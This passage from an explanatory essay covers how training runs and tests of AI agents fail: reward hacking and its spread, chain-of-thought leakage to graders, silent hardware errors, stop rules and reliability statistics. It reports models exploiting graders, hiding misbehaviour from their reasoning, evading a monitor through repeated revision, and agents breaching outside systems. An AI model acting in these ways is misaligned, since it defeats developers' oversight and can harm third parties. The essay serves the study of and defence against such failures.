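Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate the model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. But when it learned to exploit the tests, its misconduct scores were 0.37 to 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents. A model's stated values are therefore poor evidence of how further training will change it.

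*Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common mitigations may confine misconduct to certain contexts instead of removing it, and ordinary tests could then miss it.

There is now strong evidence that reward hacking happens, and good but mixed evidence that it spreads to other misconduct. Nearly all the evidence of spread comes from programming tasks where researchers gave models hints about the exploits. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which studies how reward hacking starts, lists its spread beyond code as an open question. An agent that learned to fool a mock restaurant's grader may well be harmless in other ways, but nobody has shown that yet.

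### Checking what the reward will teach

Developers can audit a grader by having people read a random sample of high-scoring attempts and judge whether each really did the task. They should read some low-scoring attempts too, since a grader that rejects correct work also distorts training. Public benchmarks, which developers sometimes reuse for practice, have similar faults. As with training data, a random sample is likely to miss rare faults. One audit at the start is not enough, because an exploit can spread through a model's behaviour within a few dozen training steps. Auditors will also overlook anything that fools people generally, as GPT-4o's flattery fooled many of its users.

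A held-out grader marks the same attempts in a different way, but its scores never affect training. If success on the training grader rises from 60% to 85% while success on the held-out grader stays near 60%, the model has probably learned to exploit the training grader. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of programming problems built on a similar principle, with 26 kinds of exploit, a vulnerable grader for each, and one secure grader. After training on some of the exploits, models from OpenAI's open GPT-OSS family more often used exploits they had not been trained on, whether or not the researchers asked them to, while models from the Qwen family did so only when asked. A developer who fixes only the known weaknesses may therefore still have a model that exploits others.

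A held-out grader misses errors that it shares with the training grader. This is a real risk if both are language models, because such models often agree on wrong answers. Held-out graders also lose their value if developers keep choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score, because this slowly selects for behavior that the held-out grader also scores too highly.

Reviewing the environment can remove exploits before the model finds them. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi, says that agents asked to repair software sometimes obtained a published repair instead of working it out. Xiaomi had a separate agent search its environments for leaked answers and other weaknesses, fixed what the agent found, and repeated the search until the agent could no longer exploit any environment. This is much more thorough than reading the code once, but it shows only that one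 agent could find nothing more. A model that improves during training may become better at finding exploits than the agent that searched. The search also doesn't reveal unrealistic conditions, such as a mock restaurant that never charges for no-shows.

Some developers also look for signs of cheating in the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Golechha and colleagues found a weakness in this method. In some runs, they penalised the model for moving far from its original behaviour. It still learned to exploit the grader, but its written reasoning was often about solving the problem properly, so anyone who relied on that reasoning would have thought the model was honest.

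Small trial runs show what a reward teaches before a company pays for full training. The developer trains a smaller model, or the same model for a short time, and compares its behaviour before and after. Repeated runs are important because results vary; Jose and Stastny used four or five for each condition. But a short trial can easily miss rare behaviour. A full run includes many more attempts, and training would reinforce any exploit that turned up. A small model may also be unable to find an exploit that a larger one finds easily. The trial also has to combine all the planned changes, because the changes to GPT-4o each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately.

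## Keeping a training run true to its plan

OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 came from a bad plan. The company chose to reward thumbs-up ratings, and nothing in its accounts suggests that the software failed to do so. A good plan can also fail if the software doesn't follow it. Suppose a developer writes a careful grader for restaurant bookings, but a programming error gives each score to the next attempt in the list. The model then earns rewards more or less at random, and reviewing the grader won't reveal the problem because the error is outside it.

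People can find a bad plan by reading it and trying it out, but to find a faulty run they have to compare the plan with what the machines did.

### What has to hold during a run

Engineers use the word invariant for a condition that must stay true throughout a process. The developer of a calendar agent might write down five for a training run:

| Part of the run | What must hold | Example of a fault |
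|---|---|---|
| Data order | The model sees each example when, and as often as, the plan states | After a restart, the program repeats old demonstrations and never reaches the two Annas |
| Settings | Every machine and training environment uses the planned settings | One environment has web access that the plan ruled out |
| Reward routing | Each score reaches the attempt that earned it, and graders see only what they should | A grader meant to see only the finished booking also receives the model's reasoning |
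| Arithmetic | Calculations are correct, apart from rounding | A worn chip multiplies two numbers wrongly |
| Checkpoints | A saved copy holds everything needed to continue | The copy includes the network but not its place in the data |

None of these faults need crash the program, and a faulty run can still produce a rising score that looks like progress.

### Chips that miscalculate

Silent data corruption occurs when hardware produces wrong results without any error message. The usual cause is a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long use. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) cites Meta, which attributed six unplanned interruptions to such corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google, which estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini.

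The researchers obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy one to see how such errors affect a model. Both machines in a pair trained the same model, with software that ran every operation in a fixed order. Healthy machines gave identical results under these conditions, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty hardware.

On the worst machine, nearly 3% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong, while on several others the rate was a few in a billion or less. Errors often came in bursts, and some values were off by a factor of more than 100. Yet they hardly changed a single training step's gradient, the set of adjustments that training calculates at each step, which was never off by more than 5.1% of its correct size.

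Over many steps the errors had a larger effect. Developers usually watch the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training text, and it stayed almost the same on both machines in each pair. But the networks drifted apart. One faulty machine made no errors for about 450 steps, and then its network quickly began to diverge from the one on the healthy machine. Networks drifted at similar speeds on most of the faulty machines, whether errors were common or rare. Ma and colleagues infer that an error mainly puts training on a different path, and that training itself then widens the gap.

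The different path is usually no worse. The researchers also further trained an existing model on six sets of multiple-choice questions, and most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's. The exception was a machine on which the loss jumped near the end of training. Its model scored 0% on a test where the healthy machine's model scored 90.8%. Similar jumps on other machines came earlier, and training recovered.

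A model that gets everything wrong would fail almost any test before release, so the most likely harm from such an event is wasted computing time. Multiple-choice scores are a weaker measure of subtle damage, such as an agent becoming worse at telling apart two contacts with the same name. The experiments also ran each model entirely on a faulty machine, which made the effects easier to see than if only one machine in thousands were faulty.

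Watching the loss will miss most of these errors. Ma and colleagues also tried checksums, which are extra sums that should agree if a calculation went right, and found them unreliable. They recommend repeating calculations instead. In one design, a spare machine repeats another machine's work at each step and compares the results. With 1,000 machines, one spare adds 0.1% to the hardware. If the spare picks machines at random, it will take 1,000 steps on average to catch a machine that errs at every step, but 100,000 to catch one that errs at one step in a hundred.

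Two newer methods repeat work more selectively. The method in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) flags adjustments that look harmful and recomputes only the latest step. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the part of the network where errors do the most lasting damage and adds lighter safeguards elsewhere, which lengthens a run by 1.65% to 6.76%. Both papers' results come from models of about 1.3 billion parameters or fewer, and Xia and colleagues injected the faults themselves.

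Injected faults may not behave like real ones, but real faults are hard to study. For example, one machine that Ma and colleagues tested produced errors at every step when they compared results once per step. When they compared results throughout each step, which slowed the machine down, it produced almost no errors.

### When two programs disagree about one model

Reinforcement learning often uses two programs. The first generates practice attempts as fast as possible, and the second calculates how to adjust the model. Both run the same network, so their probabilities for each word should match, but in practice they differ slightly. Researchers call this training-inference mismatch and have studied it a good deal since 2025.

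Rounding is one cause, because two programs that add the same numbers in a different order can get slightly different results. For example, a machine that keeps four digits gets 1,000 when it adds 0.4 to 1,000, and still gets 1,000 when it adds another 0.4. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,001. The generating program may also use fewer digits to save time, or still hold an older version of the network.

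The second program learns from the attempts it receives as if they were typical of the model. Suppose the first program generates "Saturday" with a probability of 2%, but the second calculates 1%. Saturday bookings then turn up twice as often as the second program's calculation implies. The developer can correct for this by weighting each choice by p/q, where p is the second program's probability and q is the first's. Here the weight is 0.01/0.02, or one half.

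For a whole attempt, the weight is the product of the ratios for all its words. If every ratio is 1.001, the product is about 2.7 after 1,000 words and about 22,000 after 10,000. Real discrepancies go in both directions and largely cancel. If they are random and independent, the product is typically off by only about 3% after 1,000 words and 10% after 10,000. But a few attempts with huge weights can dominate a training step, so developers often cap the weights. Capping makes training steadier but leaves some of the bias.

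A mismatch is easy to mistake for a bad reward or a poor choice of settings, because the symptom is the same: the score stalls, or it collapses after a long improvement. A direct check is to run the same finished attempts through both programs before any adjustment and compare the probabilities word by word. They should agree within a margin that the developer has set beforehand. If they don't, the developer can use the same calculation routines in both programs or keep more digits, which usually makes training slower. (The software that serves a finished model to users can have similar faults.)

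### Reasoning that reached the grader

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) explains that checking this text for misbehaviour can be far more effective than checking only actions and answers. But this works only as long as training hasn't taught the model to leave signs of misbehaviour out of its reasoning.

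A model learning to book a table might choose the wrong date in two attempts because that gets it to the confirmation page. In the first attempt, it writes beforehand that any date will do because the grader checks only for that page, while in the second it writes that it is booking the table. A grader that reads the reasoning may reject the first attempt and accept the second. Training would then reinforce the innocent wording along with the wrong booking, making the problem harder to notice for anyone who later reads the agent's reasoning.

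Anthropic planned not to train its models on their chain of thought. In a December 2025 note to the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a published report on the model and its tests), Anthropic (2025) stated that it had continued to refrain from doing so. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had let the code that calculates rewards see Claude Mythos Preview's chain of thought. The error affected about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a practice task) and also affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

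The affected episodes involved using a computer through its screen, office tasks, and a small set of science and engineering problems. The first two are close to a personal agent's everyday work.

It is unclear how much harm this did. If the reward code only checks whether a spreadsheet contains the right total, including the reasoning in its input makes no difference. But in some cases the reasoning went to preference models, which predict people's ratings and could easily give an admission of cheating a lower score. Anthropic thinks the error may have affected how well the model can reason or keep secrets without revealing it in writing, but doesn't know whether the effect was significant.

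The company's tests are partly reassuring. When it replaced the model's written reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, performance did not suffer, so the model was apparently not relying on hidden codes. In a test of carrying out a secret side task, the success rate in runs with long reasoning rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. That rise can't be confidently attributed to the error, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable than its predecessors.

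### Alex Mallen's criticism and Anthropic's response

In *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is less concerned about the affected model than about how Anthropic runs its training. An earlier, separate error had exposed reasoning during the training of Opus 4.6, in fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, mostly near the end. Mallen argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process then. If a company can't be sure that a run followed the plan, its safety assessments rest on assumptions that may be false. He expects such slips to become more common as developers hand more of the work to AI systems. Training can also hide the visible effects of a fault, which then does damage unnoticed.

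Mallen guesses that many teams built training environments separately and nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. He calls that wild speculation, but his proposed remedy doesn't depend on it. Somebody could have read 100 random samples of what the reward code received. With 8% of episodes affected, the chance that the samples would include at least one affected episode is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. To recognize the mistake, the reader would have to know that the reward code should not receive reasoning. The same audit would have had at most a 1% chance of catching the earlier, rarer error.

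Mallen estimates that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a process to catch most such errors before training should have taken a couple of weeks. Mallen is an outsider, so these estimates may well be too low. Even so, an error this large persisted through three models, which suggests that nobody was routinely testing for it.

He also credits Anthropic for disclosing the errors, and he doesn't take them as typical of its safety work, because the company relied little on readable reasoning in its case that the model was safe. An appendix to the post includes a guess that Claude models do reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, but mainly for reasons other than these errors. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed, apparently because of a fault in the plan itself, as Anthropic hadn't decided whether it wanted to prevent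 this.

Anthropic's assessment is fairly close to Mallen's. The company found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and judged that they posed no significant safety risk for a model at this level of capability. But it wrote that they reflected a standard of rigour "that would be insufficient for more capable future models".

The problem persisted in August. According to a summary posted on the investment platform Webull, a later Anthropic report put the leakage at no less than 2.7% of episodes for two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and new controls are meant to bring it below 0.1%. Because 2.7% is a lower bound, it doesn't show that the leakage had shrunk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi lists other problems from the same report, including direct training on misaligned behaviour during a production run.

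A fault of this kind can also pass to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on records from older ones, so a new model could pick up the habit of leaving things out of its reasoning even if its own training run went exactly to plan.

### Checks that catch different faults

Repeating a calculation on another chip is a good way to find a faulty one, because a healthy chip will give a different answer. It won't reveal a programming error, because the program will make the same mistake every time, such as wrongly sending a model's reasoning to the grader. Finding software errors requires tests that compare what the program does with the plan.

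Automated tests of invariants can help keep a training run true to its plan. Anthropic already uses them for security. For example, if two machines should not be able to send each other data, then whenever somebody changes the relevant code, a test checks that they still can't. A similar test for reward code could stop a run from starting if any grader would receive a field containing reasoning.

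Such a test covers only the routes its author thought of. To look for others, the developer can put a unique phrase in the reasoning of a practice attempt and search for it in everything the graders receive. Alternatively, Mallen suggests changing only the reasoning and seeing whether the score changes. To test the routing of rewards, the developer can insert attempts with known scores and check that each score comes back attached to the right attempt.

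Developers can test their monitoring in the same way. Anthropic ran a key part of its training monitor on a set of known reward hacks, and it flagged about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. In some of the cases it missed, the model had completed only the part of a task that would be graded. The monitor remained effective when a model rewrote the records once to make them look more innocent, but not when the model could revise them repeatedly using the monitor's feedback. Anthropic considers the second case unrealistic because it doesn't train models against this monitor.

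To replay part of a run, the developer restarts from a saved copy, or checkpoint, feeds in the same data with the same settings, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. If a run has 100 stretches between checkpoints, replaying five of them adds about 5% to the computation. That gives a 93% chance of catching a fault that affected 40 stretches, but only a 5% chance of catching one confined to a single stretch. Replays are also useful after a visible failure, such as a jump in the loss, because corruption may have gone on for an unknown period beforehand and the latest checkpoint may already contain the damage.

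A small rehearsal can expose a wrong setting or a missing file before the expensive run begins, though some faults appear only with thousands of machines. Testing the agent's behaviour at intervals during the run helps catch problems that the other checks miss. If an agent starts double-booking tables between two checkpoints, the developer knows roughly where in the run to look. The intervals must be short because exploits can spread quickly.

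Behaviour tests can miss a great deal even when a model passes them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a 24-hour review before the company let staff use an early version widely. The model passed, but Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not been aware of the level of risk at the time. The most worrying behaviour appeared during complex internal work rather than in the test suite, and the company then added training environments that penalise it.

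### What it means to repeat a run

The strictest form of reproducibility requires every number in the network to be exactly the same when training is repeated. Ma and colleagues achieved this between healthy machines, but each of their models fitted on one machine. In a run across thousands of machines, replacing one or changing how they divide the work can alter the order in which numbers are added, and therefore how the results are rounded. Reinforcement learning adds variation because websites change and tools respond at different speeds. A developer can avoid some of this variation by saving the practice attempts and replaying only the adjustments to the network.

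A looser standard is to repeat a short stretch of training and require the results to agree within a margin. This wouldn't work for a whole run, since tiny errors left the networks in the experiment far apart by the end.

Under the loosest standard, two runs need only produce models that behave alike on average. Such models can still answer individual questions differently. When Ma and colleagues changed the order of the training examples on a healthy machine, accuracy moved by less than three percentage points on two of the tests, but 6.7% of the answers changed on one and 18.7% on the other. Two calendar agents trained from the same plan could likewise succeed equally often but fail on different errands. The developer therefore has to test each finished model, because it may fail on tasks that a model from an earlier run of the same plan handled well.

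### Rules for stopping

Stopping a large run leaves expensive machines idle and delays a product, so it helps to decide in advance when to stop one. OpenAI introduced a rule for this in 2026, after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The rule covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol. When monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Pausing in cases of doubt is right when a run can do damage while people investigate.

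OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing used by the models it watches, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that stricter security also caused significant costs and delays. An audit of 100 reward inputs takes almost no resources by comparison, but it finds persistent errors, whereas monitoring looks for dangerous actions as they happen.

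OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. The company also held back its largest planned run while it tested its safeguards in smaller ones. Anthropic also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It resumed most of them with new monitoring but kept some closed until staff could review them by hand.

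In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model briefly gained limited internet access through a misconfiguration. An automated test of the run's settings might have caught the fault. On 1 October the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use with additional safeguards, and it has barred internet access during training of its frontier models, according to a Reuters report by Singh. Three weeks later, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

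## What testing and mathematical proof can show before release

Even when training goes to plan, nobody can read through the resulting network, so the developer has to test the finished agent. Completing 1,000 test errands without a failure wouldn't rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, because an agent with that rate would get the same result 37% of the time.

### What a clean test shows

If an agent fails each errand independently with probability p, the chance of n errands in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Testers usually rule out any failure rate that would give a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the p for which

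(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 1,000 errands without a failure, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails fewer than about 3 times in 1,000. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 errands without a failure.

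Rabanser and colleagues expect the riskiest autonomous work to need 99.9% to 99.999% reliability. Showing that an agent is this reliable would take between 3,000 and 300,000 errands without a failure. Showing that a failure happens no more than once in a million errands would take 3 million.

The rule can reject good agents. An agent that fails once in 100,000 errands is ten times better than a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires, but it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. A test plan that allows one failure needs about 47,400 trials for the same limit.

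Running 30,000 errands is feasible. At five minutes each, they take 2,500 hours, or 25 hours with 100 copies of the agent working at once. Grading them is harder, because a person who spent two minutes on each would need 1,000 hours. An automatic grader is faster, but a clean result then covers only the failures the grader can detect. If it catches half of all failures, the bound on the failure rate doubles to 6/n. If it checks only for a confirmation page, the test gives no bound on how often the agent books the wrong Friday.

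### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation engineers faced these limits long before AI agents existed. Some safety-critical aircraft equipment must have a probability of failure below one in a billion per hour. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have roughly a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked whether anyone could show that software meets such a requirement.

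They considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate and then watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the chance that it runs for another t hours without a failure is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. An observer must therefore have already seen a billion failure-free hours to have an even chance of seeing a billion more. An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can start with more confidence, but testing then adds little. For example, to reach an even chance of a million failure-free hours after a test of only 1,000 hours, the observer essentially has to believe the claim before the test begins.

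The same formula applies approximately to errands. After 30,000 errands without a failure, there is an even chance of at least one failure in the next 30,000. If users delegate ten million errands a day, those next 30,000 will take less than five minutes.

In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would have to run to produce even one failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the test would take over a million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

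They found an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day in use and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the test takes about 16 months instead of a million years. They warned that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, and that judging whether an answer is right also takes time. Personal agents partly fit this exception, because an owner might give an agent ten errands a day while a developer can run thousands an hour. This makes it realistic to test an agent against a limit of 1 in 10,000, though not to test a flight computer against a limit of one in a billion.

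*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) made similar calculations for driverless cars. In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table gives the miles of test driving needed to compare a driverless car with these rates at 95% confidence.

| What the test should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
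|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate to within 20%, if it is about the human one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate below the human one, if the car is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes the testers want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and 500 years to cover 11 billion. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the test would require 215 billion miles.

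Test driving can therefore give useful evidence about crashes but very little about deaths. Developers of agents have much the same problem. They can measure how often an agent books the wrong table, but an agent that empties a savings account once in ten million errands would probably pass any test they could afford.

Comparing a system with people is also difficult because human performance changes. Kalra and Paddock point out that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a self-driving car that was as safe as human drivers at the start of a long test might be less safe than them by the end.

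In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) thought the basic message of their first paper, published eighteen years earlier, still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt then moved to whether the test software and the program that marks the results were correct. They also argued that the lowest failure probability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much evidence it is practical to collect. It is not a fixed number such as 1 in 10,000, though their work is commonly read that way.

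### Test errands and real errands

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent real use. Tests of agents can easily violate both assumptions.

Suppose a developer reaches 30,000 trials by running 300 different errands 100 times each. If failures depend mostly on the errand, this is closer to 300 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 10,000. Rewording each errand 100 times has nearly the same weakness, because every version of an errand still involves the same calendar and restaurant.

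Unrepresentative test errands can cause larger errors. Suppose one real errand in 200 involves two contacts with the same name, and the agent picks the wrong one half the time. It then fails at least once in 400 errands. If no test errand includes two such contacts, the agent could easily pass 30,000 trials, which would suggest that it fails less than once in 10,000. That estimate is correct for the test errands, but owners would see a failure rate at least 25 times as high.

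Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. The same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another, and they knew of no way to convert a result from one environment to another. A household agent has a different environment for each owner. One owner may have 50 contacts and a tidy calendar, while another shares a mailbox with three relatives.

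A developer can make testing more like real use by drawing test errands at random from those that volunteers delegate, or by letting a small group use the agent first. But early users tend to differ from later ones, and people ask for different things once they learn what an agent can do. Models also sometimes detect a test and behave differently than in ordinary use.

Strictly, a test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested, so it may no longer hold after an update. When a programmer changes one part of an ordinary program, the rest of the code stays the same, but further training can alter any number in a neural network. Training that fixes how an agent handles birthday invitations might also change how it books restaurants. Old results may also no longer hold if the developer rewrites the agent's instructions or a booking site redesigns its form.

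Software engineers have tried to avoid assessing reliability from scratch by modelling how it grows as they remove faults. Littlewood and Strigini describe one system on which total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up early, so those that remain rarely cause failures and are slow to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

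Most of these models also assume that repairs work. Littlewood and Strigini object that a bad repair can do unlimited damage, and that the only way to be confident in a repair seems to be to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure.

A developer's record of good updates is limited evidence that the next one will be good. Suppose every update has the same chance of success, and an observer starts with no opinion about what that chance is. After n successes in a row, the observer should put the chance of another at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten good updates, that is 11/12, or about 92%. This is reassuring for an agent that suggests recipes, but a one-in-twelve chance of a bad update is far too high for one that makes payments.

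Developers can rerun the same 30,000 errands on every new version, which would be impossible with a fleet of test cars. But if they use the failures to guide the next round of training, they need new errands each time for the bound to hold.

### Looking for failures on purpose

Testers can usually find faults with much less effort by looking for the errands most likely to go wrong than by sampling ordinary ones.

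Testers can test an agent without knowing the correct answer in advance by giving it two related errands and checking whether an expected relation holds between the results. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing.

| Change | What should hold |
|---|---|
| Reword a request to invite Anna | The agent invites the same Anna |
| Raise the party from four guests to five | Only the number of guests in the booking changes |
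| Add an expensive flight to the search results | The agent still books the cheapest suitable flight |
| Shuffle the list of contacts | The invitations stay the same |

Gupta adapted this method to agents by comparing the final state of the booking system rather than the agent's words or the steps it took. The method can miss consistent errors. An agent that always invites the most recent contact named Anna will pass the rewording test even if it invites the wrong Anna both times.

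Testers can also make the tools fail. Gupta's tests included tools that timed out, refused further requests, returned only part of the data, or changed the format of their answers. Trying again solves only some of these problems. If a restaurant site returns last week's list of free tables, it will probably return the same list on the second attempt, and the agent gets no error message.

In these tests, a simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 injected faults, and an agent that also reviewed its own failures before trying again recovered from 35 of 52. The difference could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that the review helped. Recovery also needs a careful definition. If a payment goes through but the confirmation times out, an agent that tries again may pay twice. A grader that checks only whether a booking exists would count this as a recovery.

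A more systematic method is to have a program search for bad situations. Engineers use it on learned control policies, which are networks that steer a machine directly. For a driverless car in a simulator, the program might vary the speed of the car ahead, the distance to it and how wet the road is. After each run, it records how close the driverless car came to a crash. It then tries situations similar to the worst ones so far, until it finds a crash or runs out of time.

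This works well when small changes bring the system gradually closer to failure, but as Littlewood and Strigini explain, programs tend to fail on specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than under too much of some measurable stress. A near miss on the road is easy to score, but when an agent invites the right Anna, the result may not show how close it came to inviting the other one. Testers can use substitutes, such as the probability the model gave to the wrong name, but these may not lead the search to the failures that matter.

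The failure rate in such a search doesn't estimate the failure rate in use, because the search deliberately picks situations in which the agent does badly. To estimate how often owners will see these failures, the developer needs to know how common the situations are. Suppose the agent fails 20% of the time when two contacts share a name. If that situation arises in one errand in 200, it causes one failure in 1,000 errands. If it arises in one errand in 20,000, it causes one failure in 100,000.

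A search for faults that finds none doesn't show that an agent is reliable. The search may have missed the cases where the agent fails, and the rule of three doesn't apply because the trials were neither random nor representative. Developers therefore need to search for faults and repair them, then estimate the repaired agent's failure rate on new errands drawn from ordinary use.

### Proving something about a network

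Testing checks a system only on the inputs somebody tries. Formal verification means proving mathematically that the system has a stated property for every input in a stated range.

A very small network shows how it works. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and calculates

h = max(0, 2x − 1)

y = 3 − 2h.

The claim is that y always lies between 1 and 3. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1. The maximum replaces any negative value with 0, so h lies between 0 and 1. Then 2h lies between 0 and 2, and 3 − 2h lies between 1 and 3. This proves the claim for infinitely many values of x, which no number of tests could do.

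Larger networks consist mostly of calculations like these, but tracking ranges through them soon gives useless answers. Suppose a network has two identical units, h₁ and h₂, each equal to max(0, 2x − 1), and its output is h₁ − h₂. The output is always 0. But if x lies between 0 and 1, the range of each unit is also 0 to 1, and those two ranges alone show only that the output lies between −1 and 1. In a network with many layers, this looseness builds up until the proven range is too wide to be useful.

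An exact method avoids this by splitting the problem into cases. Each unit of this kind is either off, with output 0, or on, with output equal to its input. Once we fix which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear arithmetic. However, a network with 300 units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification tools rule out most of them in large groups and combine case-splitting with tighter ways of tracking ranges.

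With such tools, researchers have proved properties of control networks with a few hundred units, such as those in experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft. A typical property is that the network never advises a turn when the other aircraft is far away. Researchers have also verified image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for the much narrower claim that no tiny change to the pixels of one particular picture will change its label.

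Nobody is known to have proved a comparable property for a full-size commercial agent. One obstacle is size, since the models behind agents have billions of parameters or more. Another is that a small change to a request is harder to define than a small change to pixels, because adding the word "not" can reverse the request's meaning. An agent also runs its model many times on one errand, with results from websites in between, so a proof about the whole errand would need assumptions about how those websites behave.

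Even a far more powerful proof tool would need a precisely stated property to prove, and "the agent books the right flight" is not yet one. A developer can specify that the flight goes to Lisbon, leaves on Friday and costs less than $300. But the right flight may also have to leave after the school run, avoid an airline the owner dislikes and allow for a tight connection. Owners often don't know all their conditions until they see a flight that breaks one. An agent could therefore be proven to meet every written condition and still book a 5 a.m. departure that the owner doesn't want.

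Littlewood and Strigini described two problems with proofs. The more fundamental is that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match reality. The other is that proofs can contain mistakes, whether people or programs produce them. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce these mistakes. When they returned to the subject in 2011, the tools had improved, but they complained that nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

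### Proving something about the tools instead

Proof is much more practical for the ordinary software that carries out the model's requests than for the model itself. Suppose an owner wants the agent to spend no more than $200 a day. The payment program can keep a running total that starts each day at zero. When the model requests a payment, the program accepts it only if it would not bring the total above $200, and then adds the amount to the total.

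The proof has two steps. First, the total is 0 at the start of the day, which is below the limit. Second, if the total is within the limit before a request, it is also within the limit afterwards, because the program either refuses the payment and leaves the total unchanged or accepts a payment that keeps the total at or below 200. So the total never exceeds 200. The proof doesn't depend on the model, so it holds however badly the model was trained and whatever it has just read on a web page, and it still holds after the model is updated.

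The proof depends on its assumptions, though. It assumes that the program handles one request at a time, so the developer has to make the program enforce that. If the program handled two requests at once, it might read a total of $150 for both and add $50 for each, bringing the day's spending to $250. The owner's money is also safe only if every payment passes through this program. A correct proof about card payments would not have covered a purchase with store credit, like the one Annica Benning complained of.

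The agent could also stay within its spending limit and still spend the full $200 on the wrong things every day. Proofs of this kind limit the harm an agent can do, but evidence that it does the job properly still has to come from tests.

### What developers of open agents test

In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps in AI Agents*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) examined 157 agent projects as they stood in May 2026 on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. All had at least 100 stars, which users give to projects they like. Coding tools made up a large part of the sample, and 31 projects were personal assistants or assistants that work across several messaging channels. The researchers read each project's documentation, code, settings and tests, and counted the kinds of test they found, which could be several for one project.

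| Kind of test | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Tests of security or safety limits | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with hostile instructions or similar attacks | 8 | 5.1% |

Ordinary tests check, for example, that the program saves a user's settings. They are useful because many agent failures start as simple software bugs. Tests of security limits address risks more specific to agents. For example, browser-use, a project that lets a model operate a web browser, tests that forbidden sites stay blocked and that password fields are removed from the page data it captures. Evaluations examine the model's choices over one or more steps, such as whether it uses the expected tools in the expected order.

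The smallest group of tests covers cases where text from a web page, file or message steers the agent away from what its owner wants. Personal agents read such text all day. Among the projects where Dai and colleagues saw a path from untrusted text to a sensitive action, 97.8% had no such test.

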